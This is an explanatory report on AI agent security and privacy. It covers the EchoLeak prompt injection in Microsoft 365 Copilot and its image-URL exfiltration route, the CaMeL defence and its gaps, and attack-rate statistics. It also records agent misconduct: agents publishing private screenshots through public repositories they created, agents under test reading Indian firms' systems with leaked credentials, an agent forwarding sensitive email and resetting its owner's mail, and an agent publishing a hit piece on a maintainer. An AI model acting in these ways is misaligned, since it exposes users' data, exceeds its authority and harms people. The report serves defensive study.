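A compulsory pause before programs trade on a headline would remove the advantage of acting first, but it would have to be long. The first clear correction came 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the false AP tweet in 2013, 18 minutes after Walter Bloomberg's post in 2023, and 22 minutes after Hammer Capital's in 2025. A three-minute pause would have covered only the AP hoax, and a half-hour pause would also delay trading on accurate news. People could still trade during the pause unless the exchange closed.

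Market-wide circuit breakers would not have helped. The falls in 2013 and 2023 were far smaller than the 7% that triggers a halt, and the rule does not cover rises such as the one in 2025.

### Penalties

Punishment works best against someone like Woolcott, who had a financial motive and could be traced. In 2016, three years after the AP tweet, US prosecutors announced charges against two alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, who were both thought to be in Syria. It is still unknown who wrote the other two reports.

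Many people who spread a false report believe it. The Market Abuse Regulation partly deals with this by covering anyone who spreads misleading information they should have known was false. That standard could suit AI agents, because a regulator could ask whether the owner took reasonable care to check what the agent published. The standard would give owners a reason to require confirmation before an agent posts market news, but investors who had already sold at the low could not get compensation unless someone identified the owner.

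## EchoLeak: a hidden instruction that could make an assistant send out private data

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. An outsider could have sent one email that made Copilot send out some of that private data. EchoLeak is a well-documented case of prompt injection, in which a model treats instructions hidden in the text it reads as if they came from its user. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw to steal data.

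### What one email could have done

Copilot could read any email or file that the employee using it could read. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attack would have worked. The attacker would send the employee an email containing instructions that looked like ordinary business text. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. It would then follow the instructions and add an image to its answer, with private data hidden in the image's web address. The employee's software would load the image automatically, and the request for the image would carry the data to the attacker's server.

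Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to click on anything. The employee still had to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot had to select the attacker's email as relevant to it. Copilot could not send emails by itself, so it had less power to act than the supplier-paying agent described earlier. The data would have left through a display feature that few people would think of as a tool.

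Microsoft had three safeguards against this kind of attack, and each had a gap. A program called a classifier screened incoming text for injected instructions, but the email read like a normal request to a colleague. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed some link formats. The software also blocked images from unapproved websites, but one of the approved Microsoft services could forward an image request to the attacker.

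INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's list of software flaws, rates EchoLeak critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage could follow, not actual damage. Aim Security found the flaw in January and told Microsoft privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published the details only after the fix, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

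Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak'*, points out that researchers had already found similar flaws in a dozen products, although the victim had to click a link. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection that could extract data from an AI product in everyday use. Copilot later had another such flaw, which could have disclosed information to an unauthorised attacker and which Microsoft has also fixed (*CVE-2026-42824*).

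### Why a model obeys an email

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved emails as one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers can add markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to prioritize instructions from the right part. But this is only a learned tendency, and an attacker can look for wording that defeats it.

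The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In that attack, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs part of the text as if the website's programmer had written it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately. No one has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from other text inside a language model, which is useful because it follows instructions in ordinary language.

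Better understanding of the text would not fully solve the problem either, because users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions in a document. Someone might ask it to pay a bill using the details in a file. If an attacker has replaced the account number, the false bill can look exactly like a real one. The agent would need to know who wrote the text, which it cannot establish from the text alone.

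Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. Willison warns that developers who confuse the two may assume prompt injection only leads to embarrassing chatbot answers, and leave their customers' data exposed.

### Three conditions for a leak

An attacker can steal data this way only if an agent has three things, according to Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*:

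- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could have written
- a way to send data out

Copilot had all three. Removing any one of them would have stopped EchoLeak, at some cost to the people using Copilot.

| Condition removed | Effect on the attack | What employees would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Copilot would have nothing secret to reveal | Answers about their own work |
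| Untrusted content | The attacker's instructions would never reach Copilot | Answers that draw on emails from customers and suppliers |
| A way to send data out | The data would appear on the employee's screen and go no further | Images and links from outside websites |

Employees would lose the least from the third change, which helps explain why companies usually fix these flaws by blocking the route by which data leaves. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft also restricted the untrusted content that Copilot reads. It removed some links and images from incoming material and reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in certain contexts.

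Blocking an agent from sending data out protects only against data theft. A hijacked agent could still delete files or give its user a false answer. Agents can also expose private data by mistake, without any attacker or untrusted content.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent meets all three conditions. A tool that fetches web pages meets two of them, because a page can contain an attacker's instructions and the request for a page can carry data out. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official tool server, which could read public messages that anyone could post, open private code, and publish changes that others could see. People who use the Model Context Protocol often combine tools from different developers, so adding one harmless-looking tool can result in an agent that meets all three.

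Some agents cannot do their job without all three. The agent that pays suppliers has to read invoices from outsiders, consult the firm's private records and send money. To protect such an agent, developers need to limit what the untrusted content can influence.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL is a design for doing this, which a team at Google DeepMind and its collaborators published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The name is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the paper's own example. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document that he requested at their last meeting. The document's name and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

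1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. CaMeL's software runs the program. It gives the notes to a separate "quarantined" model, which extracts the name and address. This model has no tools, so a hidden instruction cannot make it send anything.
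3. The software tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from that value inherits the tags, so Bob's address carries a tag showing that it came from the notes.
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks the tags against a set of rules. It can then allow the action, block it or ask the user.

Suppose every recipient of an emailed document must already have permission to read it. If the notes contain Bob's usual address and he has permission, the email goes out. The table shows what would happen if an attacker had changed the notes.

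| What the attacker adds | What happens |
|---|---|
| An instruction to forward the user's whole inbox | The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and the notes cannot add one |
| A false address for Bob | The address has no permission to read the document, so the software blocks the email or asks the user |
| The name of a confidential document | The software fetches it but will not send it unless Bob has permission to read it |
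| A false account of what Bob said | CaMeL does not detect this, so a summary of the notes could repeat it |

Willison himself proposed the division between two models in 2023. The CaMeL paper pointed out its weakness, that an attacker who cannot change the plan might still change the address. The tags and rules deal with that. Computer scientists call this approach information-flow control, because it restricts where data may go based on where it came from. Microsoft has developed a similar system called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

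The rules can also block legitimate actions. If Bob had really changed his address, the software would treat the new one the same way as a false one. The user could approve it, but people who receive too many approval requests may start approving them without looking.

CaMeL would not automatically have prevented EchoLeak. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that CaMeL checks what goes into tools but not the answer the user sees. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image in the answer. To block this, developers would have to treat loading an outside image as an action with its own rule.

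### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a widely used set of simulated tasks for testing agents against prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attacker goals, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026). They cover office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Testers hide the attacker's instructions in material the agent reads, then record whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

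CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in its original evaluation, according to Tallam and Miller. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that two attacks in that evaluation were counted as successes. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, which the attacker had changed. In the other, the agent quoted some hotel reviews, and the automatic marking wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

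Garby and colleagues then tested CaMeL themselves on the 16 banking tasks, with two newer models and three runs of each task. They compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also tracks where data comes from. Randori's planning model can declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data.

| System | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks in completed runs |
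|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with its rules | 18 of 48 for both models | 0 of 588 |
| CaMeL without its rules | 32 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 |
| Randori, with three models | 31 to 36 of 48 | 2 of 1,296 |

The rules stopped every attack but cut the number of completed tasks almost in half. Several banking tasks require the agent to act on payment details in a file, which the rules forbid. Randori avoided most of this loss by allowing exceptions, but both successful attacks on it exploited one of these exceptions, again with a false bill. Garby and colleagues designed Randori, so other researchers should repeat the comparison, preferably on all four kinds of task.

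Even without the rules, few attacks succeeded, partly because of the test's design. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never include. For example, an attacker cannot steal money through an agent that plans only to summarise recent payments. The rules matter mainly in the remaining third, where the plan already contains an action that the attacker could misuse.

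### Tasks that CaMeL cannot complete

Most of the failures Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because CaMeL has to plan before it sees the data. Suppose a user asks an agent to do whatever a customer's email requests. An ordinary agent can read the email and then decide whether to issue a refund or book a call. CaMeL's privileged model cannot read the email, so it can only choose among steps it anticipated.

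The model could write a program that anticipates any instruction a file might contain, but that would defeat CaMeL's purpose. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without its rules and asked the model to follow a file's instructions, it sometimes wrote a program with a separate branch for each tool. The file's contents then determined which branch ran, so an attacker who controlled the file could control the agent.

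Agents that operate a computer screen have a milder version of this problem, because they cannot know in advance which buttons or pop-ups will appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that these agents' plans needed about ten times as many tool calls and branches as AgentDojo plans. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run would not use. An attacker could display a fake button that steered the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan.

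CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave five models a set of industrial maintenance tasks and found that CaMeL, without its rules, reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points. But even a perfect planner could not complete a task that the rules forbid. Someone also has to write those rules and keep them up to date, which could be a lot of work in a company with hundreds of tools.

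### Gaps in the guarantee

CaMeL's protection depends on its software tracking every value correctly, and Garby and colleagues found cases where it does not. Suppose a program starts with a public note that says "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays the same and the software still treats it as public, even though it now reveals that the balance is not low. This is a fault in CaMeL's software, not in the general approach. Garby and colleagues proved mathematically that their own system tracks such cases correctly.

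The protection can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL but no rules. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent passed the summary to a messaging agent as part of a request. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it also sent the summary to an outside address.

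A rule that trusted any address the user supplied would not have helped, because the messaging agent treated the coordinating agent as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues solved the problem by making agents send each other instructions and data separately, with the tags attached. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, this reduced the average attack success rate from 0.2% to zero in 949 attempts on each of five models.

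### Filters and training

Most companies rely at least partly on methods that make a successful attack less likely. They train models to ignore instructions in outside content, mark that content so the model can recognise it, or use a classifier to screen it. These methods are easier to add than CaMeL and let the agent change its plan as it works. But they do not guarantee protection, because they depend on a model recognising an attack that may look unlike anything in its training.

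Willison argues that a product that stops 95% of attacks is inadequate, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He prefers designing agents so that they cannot take certain actions at all. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), he recommends a paper that describes several such designs, all of which make an agent somewhat less useful. The best argument for filters and training is that models have become much harder to hijack since he wrote.

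Anthropic and OpenAI publish attack rates in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. The table includes figures that VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took from Anthropic's cards in 2026.

| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% within 200 |
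| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Operating a screen | 57.1% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Writing code | 7.03% on one attempt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Writing code | 2.09% on one attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Whether an attack succeeds depends as much on the setting as on the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in one coding test, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly in a chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Newer models have still improved. On the Gray Swan test, the attack success rate was 5.5% for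 Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, and OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Opus 5's result of zero is impressive, but the true rate could still be above zero. If attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

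*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that tested a wider range of models. Leading AI developers and government AI institutes helped develop the test, so it was not fully independent of the companies. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Participants could see the agent's full conversation, which made their task easier than attacking a stranger's assistant by email. But an attack counted only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and concealed it.

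### What a low rate means over many attempts

If every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. The table applies the same formula to other cases.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
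|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula tends to overestimate the danger to a single target. In a Gray Swan test, 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because almost every attack failed in some scenarios while others were easy to attack, so an attacker who had failed 50 times was often facing a hard target.

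The average rate can also make an agent look safer than it is, because attackers can choose their most effective attacks. Someone with their own copy of an assistant could privately test different emails on it. At a success rate of 0.5%, they would need about 200 attempts on average to find one that worked, and could then send only that email to other companies with the same assistant. It might not work everywhere, since each company's data and settings differ, but its success rate could be far higher than 0.5%. Some attack strategies in the competition worked on several tasks and on models from different developers.

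Repeated attempts are much less useful against a rule like the one in the example with Bob. If the software tracks the address correctly, it will refuse to send the document to a stranger every time. The attacker would have to find a fault in the software or the rules, or persuade the user to approve the email.

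## Private data exposed by agents with no attacker involved

An agent can expose private data even when nobody is trying to steal it. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes AI coding agents that published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations. Developers had only wanted screenshots to show their colleagues, but the agents put the images in public repositories (online folders of code) on GitHub, where anyone could download them. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives a more exact count of 343 and calls the organisations tech firms, although Glow's examples also include a manufacturer and a travel company.

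### Why the agents published the screenshots

When a developer changes how a program looks, colleagues usually review the change before it goes live and want to see before-and-after pictures. On GitHub, this review happens on a page called a pull request. A person can drag a picture onto that page in a web browser, but coding agents mostly work by typing commands. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but not attach a picture.

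Many agents got round this by creating a public repository, uploading the screenshots to it and linking to them from the private pull request. The reviewers could see the screenshots, so the work looked finished.

Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 5. The task was to change the colour of a header in a private Minesweeper game. GitHub fetches images in a pull request without logging in, so images stored in the private repository would have appeared broken. The agent was also trying to keep everything except the game's own file out of that repository. It concluded that "the only way" to meet both requirements was to host the images elsewhere, so it created a public repository for them.

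The agent knew that the game was private and the new repository was public, yet it pursued its goal by means nobody had authorised. It could have asked the developer to attach the pictures by hand instead.

In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software company began using the workaround to publish screenshots. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a "skill", a set of instructions that an agent can reuse. They went on to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features that were weeks or months from release.

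### What the images showed and who noticed

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the images included a utility company's billing records. At a financial firm, they showed the internal system for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

About a third of the affected organisations had developers using gitshot, a small free program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations the agent found gitshot by itself. Elsewhere the developer may have chosen it, so agents were probably not responsible for all of the 13,000 images. Glow counted images that outsiders could download, whether or not anyone did. Glow is a security vendor and gains from concern about such leaks, but other researchers could easily repeat its laboratory test.

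Companies missed the images for two main reasons. Security teams tend to check only the company's GitHub account, but in 93% of cases some of the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. Automated scanners look for passwords in text and do not read pictures. Glow could find the images because they were public and gitshot stores its images under a recognisable tag.

Glow began contacting the organisations on 9 September, almost three weeks before publishing. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow notified the company. Glow did not name the organisations, so outsiders cannot easily check how quickly they removed the images or whether they told their customers.

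### Agents under test in Indian companies' systems

The screenshots came from files that the agents were supposed to use, but agents have also read private records without authorisation. In a notice dated 15 October in its *Advisories*, India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, said several AI companies had reported that their models reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing on the internet. The models went beyond what their tasks authorised and read business records, including personal data and confidential material.

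The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed in public code and application settings. Some cloud accounts also gave users far more access than they needed. An agent can therefore gain more access as it works, since every working password it finds lets it into another system.

AI coding tools may be increasing the number of such passwords. OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026) reports that in 2025, code written with AI help leaked secrets, such as passwords and access keys, twice as often as human developers' code. The figures come from GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets. AI may not have caused the difference, since people who use these tools may be less experienced or work on different kinds of program.

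None of the Indian organisations noticed the access. Each case came to light because the AI company reviewed its agents' activity and reported it voluntarily. An organisation's monitoring may well miss an agent that logs in with a valid password and only reads data, because this can look like ordinary use.

The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) describes the CERT-In notice as India's first official account of such incidents. CERT-In did not name the organisations. Deshmukh's *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚* (2026), a Japanese version of an analysis in The Hindu, adds that the notice does not identify the AI companies, date the incidents or make clear whether anyone told the affected organisations. The notice is good evidence that agents read private records in more than one case, but it cannot be used to estimate how many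 people's data they read or how often agents under test do this.

### An agent that forwarded a private email

An agent can also give private data to someone who simply asks for it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software behind Lobstar Wilde. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, its own computer and access to the chat service Discord, and the agents also managed email accounts. Over two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

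In the third case study, a person who was not the agent's owner asked about emails containing private details. The agent refused a direct request for a social security number in one email. But when asked to forward the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, bank details and medical information.

The refusal seems to have depended on the wording, since asking for a social security number sounds suspicious and asking to have an email forwarded sounds routine. The agent apparently did not consider what the email contained or whether the person asking had any right to it. More generally, Shapira and colleagues found that their agents often misjudged who had authority over them and who owned the information they held.

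Greater secrecy would not necessarily have helped. In another case study, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to keep a made-up password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, and the researcher pressed it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so after asking for confirmation twice, it reset its email setup to protect the secret. The reset damaged its owner's property, and the agent lost access to its mail.

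The study does not estimate how often agents fail in these ways, because the researchers were looking for individual weaknesses. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored OpenClaw's security advice not to let untrusted people contact an agent directly. An owner who followed this advice would face less danger from strangers, but the agent could make the same mistake with a colleague who was allowed to use it.

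### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity helps explain these mistakes. Under this theory, privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the setting it came from. For example, a patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with the patient's employer, even though the results are equally sensitive in both cases.

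The theory describes each flow by five features. Here they are for the manufacturer's billing screenshots:

| Feature | Expected review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the information is about | A utility company | The same |
| Type of information | Billing records | The same |
| Sender | The developer | The developer's agent |
| Recipient | Colleagues checking the change | Anyone on the internet |
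| Terms of sharing | In confidence, for the review | No restrictions |

The last two rows make this a breach of privacy. Showing the same picture to the reviewers would have been fine. An agent that considered only whether the picture was sensitive could wrongly withhold it from the reviewers or wrongly publish it for everyone. The forwarded email fits the same pattern, since the agent refused to reveal one type of information but did not consider who would receive the email.

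Contextual integrity is harder to apply when people disagree about what a setting allows. Suppose a manager asks an agent why an employee is away on Thursday, and the employee's calendar lists an appointment at a cancer clinic. Most people would want the agent to say only that the employee is unavailable. They might disagree about how much it should say if the manager were also a close friend who was arranging cover for a long absence. The theory identifies the relevant facts but does not settle such cases, and an agent may not know those facts.

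### Tests of agents' privacy judgement

Shao, Li and colleagues used this theory to test language models in *PrivacyLens* (2024). They gave models everyday tasks, such as writing an email, along with private information that did not belong in the message. GPT-4 leaked some of it in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. The models did better when asked directly whether sharing the information would be acceptable, so they could often recognise a breach of privacy and still commit one during a task.

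*CIMemories* (2025), by Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, tested newer models that had access to a long record of facts about an invented user. GPT-5 wrongly disclosed only 0.1% of the protected facts after one task, but 9.6% over 40 tasks. The figure reached 25.1% when the researchers ran each task five times, because the model revealed different facts on different runs. A test that runs each task once could therefore badly underestimate how much an assistant reveals over months of use.

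The data security company Cyberhaven found a much higher rate in a test of agents that could publish documents, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven asked agents built on five models to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance. The agents had access to the relevant internal documents, which included confidential board papers and customer data. They published confidential information in 87 of 100 runs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, disclosed it in 57 of 60 runs (95%), and the other two did so in 30 of 40 (75%).

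As in *PrivacyLens*, the agents often recognised that information was confidential and disclosed it anyway. In 69 of the 87 cases, the agent never raised the confidential material with the simulated user, and in 54 it published before the user had replied. When an agent did ask, the user told it to use its own judgement. A real manager might have said no, but in those 69 cases could have done so only by separately checking the report before publication.

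Cyberhaven sells software for protecting company data, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure, though the test did not include its own product. Automated software judged the results, and people who checked 29 of the runs confirmed that confidential information had become public in all 29. A bigger weakness is that all 100 runs used one simulated company and one task, with confidential papers close at hand, so the 87% is not an estimate of how often agents leak data at work. The result does show that several models can repeatedly make the same mistake when they can both read secrets and publish.

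### Narrow permissions

The most direct safeguard is to give an agent access only to the data its task requires. An agent writing a public report on product performance does not need the board's papers. If Cyberhaven's agents had received only approved sales figures, they could not have disclosed anything else, even with poor judgement.

Permission to read should also be separate from permission to publish. A coding agent has to read private code, but it does not need to create public repositories. A credential limited to the one private repository would have stopped the agent in Glow's test from creating a public one, and the agent would have had to ask the developer to attach the screenshots. That would take a minute of the developer's time on each change. Banning public repositories in the company's GitHub account would have helped much less, because most of the images were in employees'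 personal accounts.

Narrow permissions are harder to maintain for an agent with varied work. An assistant that answers any question about a company needs wide access, and staff whose requests keep being refused may give it more. The Indian incidents show that limits on an agent's own account may not be enough if it can find someone else's password. According to Deshmukh, CERT-In advised AI developers to block outside network connections by default in research and test environments. With those connections blocked, an agent can't reach a company's system to use a password it has found.

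### Short-lived credentials

A credential that expires quickly limits how long a leak remains dangerous. If a developer accidentally publishes a database key and an agent finds it the next day, a key that lasts an hour would no longer work, while one with no expiry date could still open the database years later. Short expiry times would have been useful in India, where CERT-In observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations.

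Short-lived credentials protect against later use of a leaked key, but they would not stop an agent that found the key within the hour. They also would not help if the same file contained a permanent password that could produce new keys. They would have made little difference to the screenshots, since the agents were using their developers' accounts during ordinary work. Companies still need narrow permissions to limit what an agent can do while its key is valid.

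### Checks on outgoing data

Companies can also inspect what an agent sends before it leaves the company. Many existing checks look for recognisable text, such as a card number or the word "confidential", so they would miss a screenshot and might miss a secret the agent had reworded. Cyberhaven's agents disclosed information extracted from confidential papers as well as whole files, so blocking the original documents would not have been enough.

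Software that reads images and judges their meaning could catch more secrets, but it would also raise false alarms. Suppose a company's agents send out 10,000 files a week, ten of which contain secrets. A check that catches 90% of the secrets and wrongly flags 2% of the other files would produce nine real alerts and about 200 false ones. Only about one alert in 23 would be real, so staff may stop reading the alerts carefully.

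Checking where files are going is often easier than checking what they contain. A company could block its agents from uploading any files to repositories outside an approved list, which would have stopped the screenshots from reaching employees' personal accounts. That rule would not help when the agent is supposed to publish to a public website. In that case, a person could review the finished report, or the software could track which source each fact came from, as CaMeL does.

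### Breach notification

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a breach of personal data includes accidental disclosure, even when nobody attacked the company. The company must normally tell its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must tell them too. In India, CERT-In's 2022 rules require organisations to report many kinds of security incident within six hours of noticing them.

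A reporting deadline that starts when the victim notices the access is of little use if the victim never notices it. The Indian organisations did not detect the access through their own monitoring, and CERT-In learned of it only because the AI companies chose to report it. Requiring AI companies to tell the organisations whose systems their agents enter would address this directly. The requirement would still depend on companies reviewing their agents' activity, and a company that reviewed it less carefully would find less to report.

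Privacy law also does not cover some business secrets. The regulation protects only information about people, and the billing records in the screenshots concerned a utility company. Unless the records also identified individuals, the manufacturer's duty to tell its customer would probably depend on their contract.

### What revoking a credential can still achieve

Notification gives people a chance to protect themselves, but it does not make the information private again. The owner of a copied file can delete the original but not the copies, and may not know who has them. GitHub repositories also keep earlier versions of files, so a key can remain in the history after a developer deletes it from the current version. The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026) lists such histories among the places where CERT-In found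 exposed credentials.

What the owner can do next depends on what leaked:

| Exposed information | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Password or access key | Revoke it, so that every copy stops working |
| Bank account number | Open a new account and watch the old one for fraud |
| Plans for an unreleased feature | Remove them and limit further copying until the release |
| Medical details | Remove them, though anyone who has read them still knows |

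Unlike most leaked data, a password or key is useful only while a system accepts it, so revoking it prevents further access even if thousands of people have a copy. Glow therefore advises companies to replace any credential that is legible in a leaked screenshot, remove the image, and ask anyone with a copy to delete it. Revoking a key doesn't protect records that someone has already read, so the company also needs to check its logs for earlier use of the key.

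The replacement has to be thorough. The same CERT-In notice describes a separate campaign in which attackers used AI agents to break into Indian organisations for money. Victims that fixed only some of the weaknesses suffered another, larger attack within days.

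## An agent's published attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer programmer who had turned down its code. The article drew on public information and threatened Shambaugh's reputation, but the agent moved no money and leaked no secrets. Shambaugh described the episode in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, starting with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

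### From rejected code to public attack

Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had caused a surge of poor submissions, so the project required every new contribution to involve a person who could show they understood it.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, the same software as Lobstar Wilde. It proposed swapping one function for a faster one in three places, and reported that this cut the running time from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds, or 36%. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was for human contributors. He had found the possible improvement himself and set it aside as an exercise for newcomers, although writing it up took him longer than making the change would have. The maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile and varied too much between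 machines, so Shambaugh says they would not have merged the code anyway.

The agent then searched GitHub for Shambaugh's past work and looked for personal information about him elsewhere online. It wrote an article of about 1,100 words, posted it on its own website and linked to it under the closed request. In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed these steps and said they had taken two hours. It gave "Research is weaponizable" as one of its lessons. It later published an apology but left the article online.

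### What the agent claimed

| Claim in the agent's posts | How it stands up |
|---|---|
| Shambaugh rejected the code because an AI agent wrote it | True, but he was applying the project's policy |
| He was a hypocrite, since the project had accepted his own 25% speed-up | Misleading, because the policy concerned human involvement, not speed |
| He felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom" | Speculation about his motives |
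| He was guilty of prejudice and discrimination | Depends on treating a program as if it were a person |

Shambaugh also found invented details that the article presented as fact. He estimated, without a survey, that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked directly to its article. People who had read his account or the full GitHub discussion seemed to him less likely to side with the agent. This pattern is plausible, because someone who saw only the article would have read that a volunteer refused faster code because of who wrote it.

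### Did the agent act alone?

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the article appeared. In a statement quoted in Shambaugh's fourth post on The Shamblog, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could fix bugs in scientific software. The operator had told it to find projects, submit code, answer comments and blog frequently. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it in advance. After the agent reported the backlash, the operator told it only to "act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology, offered "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

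OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file that they can edit. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down" when it was right. The operator did not know when the line about standing down was added, so the agent may have added it. The file contained no instruction to attack anyone and included a rule against being an "asshole". But the agent had a blog to fill, was under orders not to back down and did not need to ask before acting, so it was fairly likely to end up in a public quarrel.

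Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

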